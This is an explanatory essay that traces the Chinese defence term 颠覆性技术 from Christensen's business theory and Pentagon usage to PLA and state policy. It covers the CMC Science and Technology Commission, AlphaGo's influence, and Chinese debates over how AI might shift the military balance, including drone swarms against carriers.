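# 颠覆性技术 ("disruptive technology"): the Chinese military and policy term and its application to AI

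## From an American business theory to a Chinese defence term, 1995 to 2015

颠覆性技术 (*diānfùxìng jìshù*), usually translated as "disruptive technology", is the term that the Chinese state and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, use for a technology they expect to overturn an existing military, industrial or technical order. AI is one of the most prominent examples, along with quantum technology, hypersonic weapons (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The term began as a translation from English. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used "disruptive technology" in the 1990s to explain why well-run companies lose their markets to weaker ones. American defence officials then gave the phrase a different meaning, and Chinese military writers mostly adopted that one.

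The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its theorists divide modern war into stages. In mechanized warfare, the side with the better tanks, ships and aircraft has the advantage. Informatized warfare (信息化战争) depends on networks, sensors and precision weapons. The PLA expects the next stage to be intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI will be as central as information technology is to informatized warfare.

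### Christensen's mechanism

Christensen and Joseph Bower introduced the phrase in a 1995 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Disruptive Technologies: Catching the Wave". Christensen's book *The Innovator's Dilemma* followed in 1997. In *克里斯坦森的破坏性创新理论* ("Christensen's Theory of Disruptive Innovation"), 斯, 刘 and 巫 (2020) remind Chinese managers that the theory is narrower than the popular use of the term.

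Disruption starts with an established firm that keeps improving its product for its most demanding customers, who also pay the most. Eventually the product is better than many buyers need. A newcomer then offers something worse by the usual measures, but cheaper, simpler or easier to get. It sells to the bottom of the market, or to people who could not buy such a product before. The established firm could copy the newcomer's product, but a cheap version would reduce its own profitable sales, so it leaves the bottom of the market alone. The newcomer's product improves, and once it is good enough for mainstream customers, they switch. The old firm retreats into a shrinking market until it has none left.

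In a 2015 restatement of his theory, summarised in Feloni's *4 common misconceptions about disruption from Clay Christensen*, Christensen uses Netflix as his example. Netflix began by posting DVDs to people who did not mind waiting a few days and did not care about new releases. Blockbuster, the big rental chain, had little reason to compete for them. Streaming later made Netflix attractive to Blockbuster's core customers too.

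The low price and poor early performance are essential to the theory because they explain why a strong, sensible firm does not respond in time. Without them, "disruption" means only that something new beat something old. Christensen complained in 2015 that the word was close to becoming a meaningless buzzword, and 斯 and colleagues report similarly loose use in China, where some entrepreneurs apply it to any upheaval in an industry.

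### The Pentagon's version

The defence meaning drops two of Christensen's conditions, lower cost and lower initial performance. Alan Shaffer, then director of plans and programs in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, compared the two meanings in *Disruptive Technology* (Shaffer 2005), a set of slides for a defence science conference in Charleston. The slides gave Christensen's version as the "textbook" definition, then a "non-textbook" one under which neither condition matters for defence systems. Shaffer emphasised a rapid move from an old, stable technology to a new, dominating one, and the surprise that gives one competitor an advantage. Such a technology overturns a market in business, while in military affairs it causes a fundamental change in "force structure, basing, and capability balance", meaning which units a country has, where it stations them, and how their abilities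 compare with a rival's.

Shaffer's military examples included radar replacing human spotters, night-vision goggles replacing flares, and intercontinental missiles replacing bombers. Intercontinental missiles were not cheap products for the low end of the market. Shaffer also used "disruptive" for a type of threat in which foreign competitors acquire breakthrough capabilities to cancel American advantages in a particular field.

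Others shared Shaffer's usage. The American defence industry discussed the subject at NDIA's *3rd Annual Disruptive Technology Conference* (2006), where Shaffer moderated a panel on policy. Christensen's meaning was also still in use. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the head of the consultancy Innosight had explained "sustaining" and "disruptive" innovation at its October 2005 conference. Chinese readers could therefore have picked up either meaning from American defence circles.

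By the early 2010s the favourite American synonym was "game-changing". The Rapid Reaction Technology Office, a Pentagon unit that built prototypes quickly, described its purpose as producing "game-changing capabilities". Its NeXTech project was a series of workshops and war games on future weapons. According to Live Science's *US Military Brainstorms Future Game-Changers*, participants at the first workshop could not agree on what the phrase meant. One case they discussed was George Custer, who had Gatling guns available before the battle of the Little Bighorn but left them behind because army doctrine treated them as artillery, so they had no effect on the battle.

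NeXTech fed into *Game Changers*, a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, FitzGerald, Sayler and Brimley (2013) urged the United States to maintain its technological dominance rather than assume it. According to Defence Web's news article about the report, *Game changers* (2013), they defined a disruptive or game-changing technology as one or more technologies applied to a relevant problem in a way that "radically alters the symmetry of military power between competitors" and immediately makes the policies, doctrines and organisation of all sides out of date.

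This definition identifies a disruptive technology by its effect, which has an obvious weakness. Cheney Peters and Krajewski raised it when they reviewed the report for a maritime security website, using the report's own example, the German Blitzkrieg of 1940. Krajewski pointed out that Germany's opponents knew tanks, aircraft and radios well, but the Germans had a better idea of how to use them together. If disruption depends so much on how a technology is used, nobody can tell from the technology alone whether it will be disruptive. The CNAS framework partly accounts for this, since it requires a concept and a relevant problem as well as a technology. But a government that wants a list of technologies to fund will tend to leave out the concept and the problem.

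American usage has changed little since. *Disruptive technologies in current and future warfare*, published in 2025 by INSS at the US National Defense University, still defines such technologies by the changes they make to capabilities and to balances of economic, political and military power.

### What Chinese planners already had

China had its own terms for beating a stronger opponent well before it adopted 颠覆性技术. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, traced them in *杀手锏 and 跨越发展*, published in The Strategy Bridge in 2017. The PLA saw from the 1991 Gulf War how far it had fallen behind the United States in networked, high-technology war, and began to "informatize". In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it an accident, but Chinese leaders doubted this, partly because they thought American intelligence was too good to make such a mistake.

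The Central Military Commission reportedly held an emergency meeting and decided to speed up work on 杀手锏 (*shāshǒujiǎn*) weapons. The word, translated as "trump card" or "assassin's mace", alludes to a folktale in which a fighter fells a stronger enemy with a hidden weapon. Jiang Zemin, who then chaired the commission, reportedly directed that China develop whatever the enemy feared most. The result was the 995 Plan, a secret weapons programme whose projects China has never disclosed. The DF-21D, a ballistic missile for attacking aircraft carriers, is supposed to be one of them, but the evidence goes back to a 2012 talk that is no longer online.

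A trump card is a weapon against a particular opponent's weak spot. Aircraft carriers are valuable and hard to hide, so China built a missile to hit them. The United States could keep its lead in carriers and still find them dangerous to use near the Chinese coast. "Leapfrog development" (跨越发展) is more ambitious. The latecomer skips a generation of technology and competes in the next one, where the leader's old advantage counts for less. A driving metaphor, 弯道超车 or "overtaking on the bend", expresses the same hope that a latecomer can pass the leader when the technology changes. Kania argues that the PLA was moving from the trump card towards the leapfrog. In August 2014 Xi called on it to advance military innovation and close the gap as rapidly as possible, and in December, at a conference on armaments, he stressed "innovation-driven development".

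American policy gave this some urgency. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, the US defense secretary, launched what became known as the Third Offset, which he described as "game-changing", and his deputy, Robert Work, then named AI and autonomy among its technologies (CNAS, 2020). An offset uses emerging and disruptive technologies to restore a military advantage (NDU Press, 2016). Work argued in December 2015 that the United States had lost its old advantage in guided weapons because rivals had caught up. The Third Offset is also directly linked to the 2013 definition through Shawn Brimley, who co-wrote *Game Changers* and, with Work, the report that CNAS later called the Third Offset's intellectual foundation.

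The PLA had spent two decades catching up with one American revolution in warfare. Drawing on Chinese military publications, Kania argues in The Strategy Bridge that the PLA feared a second would put it a generation behind again. That fear would explain why people in China readily adopted an American term for technologies that upset the balance of power. Such technologies could undo the PLA's progress or let it skip ahead.

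### Two translations and some misplaced credits

Chinese has two established translations of Christensen's "disruptive". Business scholars often write 破坏性, from a verb meaning to destroy or damage. Defence and policy writers prefer 颠覆性, from 颠覆, to overturn, which can describe a capsized boat or a derailed train. The same verb appears in Article 105 of China's Criminal Law, which makes "subversion of state power" (颠覆国家政权) a crime and which prosecutors have used against political dissidents. The state also promotes 颠覆性 technology in its plans, but there the thing to be overturned is a rival's advantage or an old industry rather than the state itself.

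The choice of word probably matters a little. Something can be destroyed without anyone else rising, while 颠覆 suggests that top and bottom change places. 斯 and colleagues use 破坏性 ("destructive") in their title, but they use the verb 颠覆 to explain the theory's point that the weak must rely on innovation to topple the strong.

By 2015, Jing Xiangxin, Suo Xingwen and Geng Yifeng had reviewed the development of disruptive technology, and drawn lessons from it, in a survey article in 国防科技 (*National Defense Science & Technology*), the journal of a PLA university. Later Chinese authors took foreign definitions of the term from the article. One, from Fraunhofer's centre for technological trend analysis in Germany, describes technologies that "change existing rules" and eventually the way armies fight.

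Such definitions were sometimes credited to the wrong source as they passed from one Chinese text to another. *The Strategic Connotation and Policy Enlightenment of the Concept of Disruptive Technology* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) attributes to CNAS the idea of a technology that completely upsets the military balance among rivals and makes existing policies and organisations useless. *Disruptive Technological Revolution and Future Trends Outlook* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) credits the US Department of Defense with a very similar sentence, about technologies that solve problems in ways that rapidly break the balance of power between adversaries. Both almost certainly go back to *Game Changers*, which contains both the outdated policies mentioned by Liu and colleagues and the "relevant problem" echoed by Bao and colleagues. Crediting the Department of Defense is an understandable mistake,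 since a Pentagon office ran the project behind the report, but it presents a think tank's proposal as official American doctrine.

The same caution applies to the definition attributed to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Liu and colleagues report that DARPA defines disruptive technology as cutting-edge technology that "can change the rules of the game", but their source is a 2015 Chinese book about the agency. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of DARPA's own wording, though it may fairly summarise the agency's thinking.

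### The Chinese Academy of Engineering's definition

The study by Liu and colleagues is the most careful Chinese attempt to sort out the term's history and definitions. It came from a project on disruptive technologies that the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state advisory body, set up in 2017. Its history is shaky because it dates Christensen's first use of the term to 1995 but places it in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, confusing his article of that year with the book. Its comparison of definitions is more useful.

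Liu and colleagues sort definitions of the term by who wrote them. Academics work from business cases, so they see a newcomer challenging an established firm, either by changing the measures on which products compete or by breaking an old line of technical development. Think tanks define the term to suit their clients, and concentrate on where disruptive technologies come from and how to recognise them. Governments and armed forces look at the effect on state power. Japan's government, for instance, stressed large changes to industry and society together with large risks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the idea has spread from market competition to defence and then to national strategy, and they offer their own definition "from the national perspective". Under this definition, a disruptive technology opens a new technical path through new principles, new combinations or new applications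 of science. It also wipes out or rearranges traditional industries, decisively affects how society's technical systems are upgraded, or rebuilds the country's existing foundations, capabilities and structure.

In Chinese, that last phrase is 基础、能力、结构 ("foundations, capabilities, structure"), from *颠覆性技术概念的战略内涵及政策启示* (刘, 李 and colleagues, 2018). Liu and colleagues had earlier quoted Shaffer as speaking of military "structure, foundation, and capabilities", but Shaffer's slide has "force structure, basing, and capability balance". It looks as though "basing", the stationing of troops, became "foundation" in the Chinese translation, and the remark then helped to shape a definition about the foundations of a whole country.

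The definition is very wide. Liu and colleagues allow for "high-end disruption", in which an expensive, superior product enters at the top of the market, so even commercial technologies no longer have to meet Christensen's conditions. They call China's high-speed railways a revolutionary force, although China built them by importing, absorbing and integrating foreign technology on an enormous scale. It is hard to think of a large and successful technology that this definition would exclude, and the definition is even harder to apply in advance. *颠覆性技术识别研究进展* (曹, 于 and 吴, 2024), a survey of methods for identifying disruptive technologies, still listed an unclear definition and poor ability to predict among the field's main faults. The survey appeared in the same journal as the 2015 article.

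Liu and colleagues write that the United States uses disruptive technology to upset the status quo and establish absolute superiority. China, they say, must both explore the frontier, in fields such as quantum communication and AI, and repair its weaknesses in core technologies, which the trade war with the United States had exposed. Their description of China seems right for a country in its position, but their description of the United States is only partly right. American writers did want dominance, but they were mostly afraid of losing it. As Cheney Peters and Krajewski note, *Game Changers* argued that a dominant power has less reason to develop revolutionary technology than a weaker one, which gains more from it.

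By that reasoning, disruption is naturally the challenger's strategy, as it was for Christensen, and Liu and colleagues write of the strategic opportunities it gives latecomers. Christensen saw the low end of the market as the latecomer's way in, but Liu and colleagues treat it as a trap in which China is "locked" and from which disruptive technology offers an escape.

Drawing on the American example, they argue that existing institutions will suppress a technology that threatens them, so China needs a separate programme for risky research, outside its ordinary system for managing science. 曹, 魏 and colleagues (2018) also recommend a special zone "outside the body" (体外) in a companion paper, *DARPA的颠覆性技术创新及其启示*, but warn that hardly any of DARPA's many imitators have matched its results.

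## The Science and Technology Commission and the link to AI, 2016 to 2018

The PLA already had a body for emerging technology when 曹 and colleagues recommended a special zone for disruptive technology at the end of 2018. The Central Military Commission had set up its Science and Technology Commission (军委科技委) in January 2016. A year later its director, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, told the Chinese press that AI would bring about a military revolution and that the PLA had to disrupt others or be disrupted.

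### An armaments committee moves up

The commission descends from the bodies that ran Chinese weapons development. In 1982 Beijing merged three of them into a single organisation for defence science and industry, which answered to both the Central Military Commission and the State Council, China's cabinet. In 1998 the PLA created a General Armament Department to develop and buy weapons, which took over the older organisation's science and technology committee. Zhu Guangya, a physicist from the nuclear weapons programme, was the committee's first director under the new department.

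The reform of January 2016 abolished the General Armament Department and gave most of its work to a new Equipment Development Department. The science committee became a separate commission directly under the Central Military Commission. It has a general office, a bureau for innovation and a bureau for strategy. It ranks one grade below the PLA's theatre commands, which would direct operations in a war. China's 2019 defence white paper lists its duties as managing strategy for defence science and technology, leading work on cutting-edge technology, and promoting "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing research and resources between the armed forces and the civilian economy.

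According to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a CNAS study of Chinese military AI, the commission guides research at a high level, while the Equipment Development Department and the equipment departments of the individual services set requirements and pay for development and testing. Those departments also controlled several of the budgets for AI projects under the 2016–20 five-year plan. The commission therefore had more say over the direction of research than over what the PLA bought. Kania thought it was too early to tell whether so many overlapping bodies would help Chinese AI or produce waste.

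The commission has some money of its own. Chinese university researchers list grants from its "defence science and technology innovation special zone" (国防科技创新特区), a funding scheme rather than a place. In 2018 it set up a rapid-response group in Shenzhen to find commercial technology with military uses. It also works with civilian ministries. In August 2017 it and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a joint plan for military-civil fusion in research.

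### Is it a Chinese DARPA?

Kania suggested that the commission, together with a new committee for guiding military research, might be meant to do roughly what DARPA does. The commission and DARPA both stand above the individual services and look for technologies that the services would not develop by themselves. 曹 and colleagues do not discuss the commission, but their study allows a stricter comparison.

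They describe DARPA as a small agency, with about 200 staff, roughly half of them project managers, and an annual budget of around $3 billion spread over more than 200 projects. But they do not think that copying this structure is enough. The US Department of Homeland Security copied it and even hired a former deputy director of DARPA, and its version has attracted criticism ever since. They think it mattered more that DARPA almost did not survive. In 1958, the year it was founded, it lost its space work to NASA, and with it almost two-thirds of its budget. The army, navy and air force were hostile. To survive, DARPA took on hard problems that the services did not want, and it learned not to guard any field as its own. It keeps no permanent laboratories and hands a project over once the idea has been shown to work. About a quarter of its staff leave each year, and directors stay for about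 30 months on average.

From this 曹 and colleagues conclude that the greatest obstacle to disruptive innovation is the organisation itself. This is Christensen's argument about firms, applied to ministries, and their commercial example is Kodak, which invented the digital camera and then lost its business to it. Their special zone would be small and flat, work only on the earliest stage of a technology, and stay outside the existing system's budgets, procedures and values. It must "cut off its buttocks" (削去屁股), meaning it should not be based on any particular department's interests, and "chop off its hands and feet" (砍掉手脚), meaning it should not build up large facilities.

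Much of this is lost in the journal's English version. There, *Enlightenment of Disruptive Technological Innovation of DARPA* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2018) recommends an "independent" organisation, which is not quite the same as one "outside the body" (体外). DARPA is outside the ordinary system of military research, but it is hardly independent, since it belongs to the Pentagon and depends on it for money. The translation also mistakenly describes a director of DARPA as an exile in Siberia, whereas in the Chinese the Pentagon moved the agency out of its building, which felt like exile to Siberia.

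By these standards, the commission only partly resembles DARPA. It is above the services and deals with early research, but it also writes strategy and manages relations with civilian science, which are jobs for a headquarters. It grew out of the system that a special zone is supposed to escape. The name of its funding scheme suggests that officers knew this and tried to keep some of the money outside that system. It is much harder to find out from public sources whether the scheme's project managers can back an unpopular idea and keep their jobs when it fails.

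Chinese authors evidently did not think the commission had settled the matter. 王 and 余 (2021), a philosopher of engineering and a specialist in military management at the PLA's National Defense University, were still proposing a reform. *走向二元治理结构* ("Towards a Dual Governance Structure") proposed two parallel equipment systems, one with plans, procedures and tight control for ordinary projects, and another with markets, fast-track approval and looser control for disruptive ones.

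By August 2026, two successive heads of the commission had lost their places in China's national academies, with no official announcement, according to Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026). One was Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, who joined the commission as a deputy director in 2018 and later became its director. The Chinese Academy of Engineering removed his profile from its website that August. Removal from an academy is not a criminal charge. The same academy had already dropped three other defence scientists in March, specialists in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance, as Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) reported in *PLA Watch #18*.

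The purge reached as high as the Central Military Commission, which has lost six members since about 2023, according to *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two of them, Zhang Youxia and Li Shangfu, had earlier run the Equipment Development Department, so both halves of the old armaments system have lost former chiefs. 曹 and colleagues admired DARPA's rapid turnover because it brought in new ideas. A purge also produces turnover, but it probably makes those who remain less willing to back risky projects.

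### AlphaGo and the general

In March 2016, two months after the commission's creation, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Chinese writers have long associated Go, an ancient Chinese game, with strategy, and the result made a strong impression on the PLA. Kania reports high-level seminars on the match and argues that a game, rather than a war, had shaped the PLA's thinking about AI. By early April, *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal, had published a summary of a workshop on what the match implied for command decisions.

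On 18 March, three days after the final game, the PLA writer Chen Hanghui published an article on the PLA's news website titled 人工智能:颠覆性改变"游戏规则" ("Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game"). The title combines the Chinese word for "disruptive" with the American cliché about changing the game. Kania's 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge, *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, cites Chen for the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which machines make decisions too quickly for human commanders to keep up. People would then supervise the fighting without making each decision.

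This discussion began before AlphaGo. Kania's notes also list an article by Pang Hongliang in the *PLA Daily* of 28 January 2016, six weeks before the match, announcing the dawn of an "intelligentized" military revolution. She cites it as evidence that the PLA was studying American projects, particularly the Third Offset. PLA researchers had also examined Deep Green, a DARPA programme of the 2000s meant to predict how a battle might develop and compare a commander's options. AlphaGo added a public demonstration that a machine could beat the best human at something that looked like strategy.

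The Go match was a good reason to investigate AI for command, but weak evidence that it would work there. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself any number of times. Commanders have none of these advantages, although one Chinese commentary that Kania quotes likens the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. Kania doubted that the PLA could easily collect the data on its own and enemy forces that it would need to train algorithms. Some PLA writers also warned that AI was not "all powerful".

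Liu Guozhi gave the idea official backing. On 7 March 2017, during the annual session of China's legislature, the *PLA Daily* published his views under a headline about AI accelerating military change. Liu said that the world was on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution and was entering an "era of intelligentization". He said AI would change the make-up of units, their style of fighting, their equipment and how they generate combat power. He told the PLA to seize the opportunity for 弯道超车 (overtaking on the bend), which Kania translates as changing paradigms. In the next sentence he warned, in Kania's translation, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In October 2017 Liu used the metaphor again, presenting military intelligentization as a chance for the PLA to overtake.

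The slogan resembles Christensen's warning to market leaders, but the PLA was still catching up. Liu was appealing to the PLA's hope of skipping ahead and its fear of falling a generation behind again. Liu also had an institutional reason to say this, as head of a young organisation that worked on emerging technology. The statement is good evidence of what the commission wanted the PLA to believe, but weaker evidence that the rest of the PLA believed it.

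In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Zhu (2017), in *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, an opinion article for *China Daily*, took the result as a sign that AI would be at the centre of the next technological and industrial revolution. Zhu also asked what should be done about the security problems that badly used military AI might cause. The Chinese government published its national AI plan less than two months after the match.

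### What the state texts call disruptive

Anyone who has read only Liu might expect the government's own documents to treat AI as the main disruptive technology. They mostly do not.

In May 2016 the Communist Party and the State Council issued an outline for "innovation-driven development". It instructs officials to watch for 颠覆性技术 that could make existing investment, talent, technology, industry and rules "return to zero" (归零), and to try to overtake on the bend. Its examples include quantum information, aerospace technology, 3D printing, intelligent robots, driverless cars, stem cells and hydrogen energy. AI itself is not on the list, though robots and driverless cars depend on it. 曹 and colleagues later repeat the passage about returning to zero almost word for word, without citing the outline.

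That summer the State Council followed with a science and technology plan for 2016–20. The plan describes disruptive technologies as those "able to change or partly change" (能够改变或部分改变) the pattern of science, the economy, society or the environment. Because partial change is enough, this test is even easier to meet than the Academy of Engineering's later definition. AI appears this time, alongside mobile internet and quantum information. But it was not among the plan's original large national projects, whose fields included big data, intelligent manufacturing and robotics. Kania records that the science ministry added an "AI 2.0" project only in early 2017.

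The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. The passage on international competition calls AI a "strategic technology" (战略性技术) that will lead the future. A different passage, on uncertainty and risk, calls it "a disruptive technology with a wide influence" (影响面广的颠覆性技术) that may change the structure of employment, strain law and social ethics, violate personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The risks described are to government administration, economic security and social stability.

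So in the country's main AI policy, part of what AI might overturn is China's own social order. The phrase recalls the older, political sense of 颠覆 and does not show that Beijing saw AI as a weapon against American power. The plan does include military uses, such as support for command decisions, war-gaming and simulation, and defence equipment, but it does not describe them as disruptive. The word is favourable in the plan's principles, where the State Council hopes for "transformative, disruptive breakthroughs" (变革性、颠覆性突破) in AI theory, methods and tools.

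Xi Jinping brought the term into the military's own vocabulary on 1 August 2017, in a speech for the PLA's 90th anniversary. He called for faster development of "strategic, frontier, and disruptive technologies" (战略性、前沿性、颠覆性技术), and for science and technology to contribute more to combat effectiveness. The sentence mentions no specific technology, so anyone with a project to promote could quote it, whether they worked on hypersonics or AI.

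In October, Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress treated disruptive technology and military AI separately. 颠覆性技术 comes last in a list of four kinds of innovation that China should emphasise, after key generic technologies, leading frontier technologies and modern engineering technologies. The list is in the passage on making China a strong country in science, space, transport and other fields. In the passage on the armed forces, Xi called for faster "military intelligentization" (军事智能化) and did not use the word "disruptive". The PLA thus had separate official instructions to pursue AI and disruptive technology, and the link between them came from officers such as Liu.

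### A list without AI

Three months after the congress, Bao and colleagues published a forecast of disruptive military technology. It opens with Xi's August sentence, which they call their fundamental guidance. If AI had already become the leading example of a disruptive technology, it should be prominent in this forecast.

They set four conditions for a disruptive technology. It must be new enough to upset the mainstream technical approach. It must be forward-looking and allow a leap rather than a small improvement. It must lead to breakthrough applications. Its effects must be deep enough to change the rules of war, industrial models or business processes. The first condition is nearly circular, because it requires a disruptive technology to have disruptive effects. The other three are matters of degree, with no threshold given for the size of the leap or the depth of the effects.

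Eight technologies then receive entries of their own:

- metamaterials, artificial structures that bend radio waves or light in unusual ways and could make missiles harder to detect
- atomic gyroscopes for very precise navigation
- reusable spacecraft
- hypersonic vehicles
- laser weapons
- high-power microwave weapons, which damage electronics
- technology for fighting over networks and the electromagnetic spectrum
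- brain-computer interfaces, which would let a soldier control equipment directly by thought

Bao and colleagues do not give AI its own entry. It appears later, as "artificial intelligence weapons", in a list of new-quality combat forces (新质作战力量), the official label for military capability built on emerging technologies. They also expect future operations to be "intelligent" and say that brain-computer interfaces will make weapons more intelligent. They plainly knew about AI and thought it mattered, but did not make it one of their main cases.

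The four conditions cannot explain why AI was omitted, because it would meet all of them at least as easily as the atomic gyroscope. The authors recommend the gyroscope because it could be four or five orders of magnitude more precise than existing instruments. Christensen would still have called it a sustaining innovation, because it improves navigation, which armed forces already value and pay for. Hypersonic vehicles have a better claim to be disruptive, since the authors expect them to make traditional missile defences ineffective.

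The authors' background is a more likely explanation. Bao Weimin specializes in the guidance and control of missiles and spacecraft, and half of the list would interest him professionally. Lists of disruptive technologies probably depend a good deal on who writes them, especially when the official formula leaves the choice open. But background does not decide everything. Liu Guozhi built his scientific career on high-power microwaves, which are on Bao's list, yet he chose to talk about AI.

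## How AI is expected to overturn the military balance, 2018 to 2026

Around 2018, PLA writers began to explain how software could offset an aircraft carrier, which Liu Guozhi's slogan about disrupting or being disrupted leaves unexplained. They wrote mostly short articles for military newspapers. Iida (2020), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, surveyed these writers in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* ("The Military Impact of AI as Seen by the PLA") and found none who thought AI would matter little. The government was more cautious in its 2019 defence white paper, which described war as moving rapidly towards the informatized form, with only the first signs of intelligentized warfare in view.

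Some of these articles argue from history. Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defense University, held that each way of producing goods brings its own way of fighting: farming brought spears, industry brought tanks, and AI will bring a 颠覆性 (disruptive) change in the form of war. This analogy doesn't explain how the change would happen, but the more practical articles do offer a mechanism. No single author applies the whole mechanism to one battle, but its parts fit together in a case that Chinese strategists care about, an attack on an American carrier in the western Pacific.

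### A swarm against a carrier

The argument begins with speed. John Boyd, an American air force colonel, described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that no longer exists. To hit an aircraft carrier, the PLA has to pick it out from other ships, track it, and send its position to the weapons before that information is out of date. A 2019 commentary in a Chinese defence newspaper described drones doing most of this work. Unmanned scouts would replace crewed patrol aircraft, and large high-altitude drones would relay communications and help guide long-range missiles. Zhang and Meng (2026), in the *PLA Daily* article *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the Change in Cognition in Intelligentized Warfare"), write that algorithms can combine such data in seconds or milliseconds,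 and can identify an enemy commander's habits from intercepted communications.

Machines process signals faster than people do, but that speed helps only if useful signals reach them. A carrier group can turn off its radars, send out decoys and jam the drones' links. Some PLA writers have warned that an enemy could feed an AI system false information, or that the system could fail in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

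Next, commanders and machines decide together. Dong Jianmin argued in 2019 that human brains and senses cannot keep up with the data from a modern battlefield, so a commander deciding alone will be too late. In Zhang and Meng's version, the machine lists possible plans with their odds and costs, and the commander picks one that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

In the *PLA Daily* in 2019, Yuan Yi and two co-authors proposed limits on machine command. They argued that machines should command fast tactical actions such as missile defence and make some decisions in planning a campaign. People should decide when to start or end a war, control weapons of mass destruction, and directly command politically sensitive tactical actions. Sinking an American carrier with thousands of people aboard would be among the most politically sensitive, so by this reasoning a person would have to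 command it. That would slow the decision loop when speed matters most, unless leaders had approved the attack in advance.

The third step puts unmanned systems at the front and moves people to the rear. Lan Shunzheng, a think-tank researcher, described swarms of dozens, hundreds or even thousands of drones, some of which scout while others jam or strike. The swarm can carry on after losing many drones, and the defender uses up expensive weapons on cheap targets. The aim is to saturate the defences by sending more drones than they can stop at once. If a carrier group can stop 50, for example, an attack by 60 gets ten through.

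The Soviet navy built costly ships and bombers in the 1970s and 1980s to saturate the defenses of American carriers, as Jia and Wang (2020) note in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Influence of AI on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"). They expect AI to make saturation cheaper. Training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs $3 million to $11 million, but a military can copy trained software to every new drone. They also invoke Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so doubling the number of equally good units quadruples its strength. They call this growth exponential, but it is quadratic. The law also describes two forces shooting at each other, so it is a poor fit for drones that crash into a ship.

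This step has the best evidence from real wars. In *抢占“智”高点* ("Seizing the Intelligent High Ground"), Long, Yin and Sun (2026) compare Iran's Shahed-136 drone, which costs $20,000 to $50,000, with a Patriot interceptor, which costs up to $4 million. At that price, one interceptor costs as much as 80 to 200 drones. They also report that unmanned systems carried out about 80% of strikes in the war in Ukraine. But a carrier moves, and it may be hundreds of kilometres from land. A drone needs range and speed to reach it and a large warhead to damage it, all of which raise the drone's price. Small drones need a larger aircraft or ship to bring them close, and the defender can attack that instead.

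The contest then extends to what Chinese writers call the cognitive domain. Li Yi wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2020 that the aim was to weaken a commander's ability to decide and will to resist. Against a carrier, this could mean decoys that imitate a second attack, or forged messages that make the admiral hesitate. Deception of this kind has often worked in war. Dong went much further and imagined controlling an enemy's thoughts and consciousness, which remains speculation.

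If all of this works, the American lead in carriers will matter less, which was also the purpose of the DF-21D missile. This also assumes that the Americans do not adapt. They can use AI to detect drones sooner, build cheap interceptors and send out swarms of their own, so the technology may change how the two sides fight without changing which side wins.

### The case for a smaller change

Some PLA writers expect AI to change warfare less radically. In 2018, two writers from an army infantry academy called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, thought AI might eventually matter as much as nuclear weapons, but said this depended on how the technology developed. Iida suggests that the disagreement comes from different guesses about AI progress. Intelligentized warfare will be an entirely new kind of warfare if machines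 soon replace human intelligence, but a gradual improvement on informatized warfare if they only assist it.

Jia, of China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang, of Peking University, make the most thorough case for the second view. They call AI a 颠覆性技术, which they translate as "Disruptive/Game-changing Technology", but conclude that it is an "enabler" (赋能器) that improves existing military systems. So an author who calls AI disruptive may still expect only moderate change.

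The first part of Jia and Wang's argument is that the AI of their time sorted data and was good at tasks with clear rules and measurable goals, such as playing Go or recognising images. They criticise Yuan Yi for inferring from AlphaGo's victory that computers could imitate human intuition. This part of the argument is now dated, because general-purpose language models write software and work across many subjects. Jia and Wang themselves ended by warning that AI might make a sudden leap.

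The second part, about physics and geography, has held up better. Modern forces depend on what Jia and Wang call key nodes: command centres, airfields, large radars and carriers. A carrier is especially valuable because it gathers information, commands and strikes. Swarms can spread some of this work among many small machines, but a small drone cannot carry a huge radar or replace an airfield. Jia and Wang therefore accept much of the PLA's argument about attacking carriers but deny that either side could do without them.

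They then conclude that AI makes war between China and the United States less likely. They argue that each side is already deterred by the other's ability to wreck its key nodes, and that AI strengthens this deterrence by making the threat greater.

This is the weakest part of their article. They say nuclear deterrence is stable because each side could still retaliate after a first strike. They do not think conventional forces can do this yet, and say only that swarms might make it possible in the distant future. Until then, better weapons against carriers and airfields also give each side a reason to shoot first.

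Jia and Wang are more convincing on nuclear weapons. Drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened missile silos. They would struggle to find every mobile launcher in China's mountains or every submarine in the ocean, and an algorithm cannot analyse a signal that no sensor has picked up. Ballistic missiles in the later stages of flight are too fast for drones to intercept. Jia and Wang do acknowledge that an underwater drone hunting China's attack submarines could also threaten its nuclear-armed ones, and that Beijing might not be able to tell which the Americans were after.

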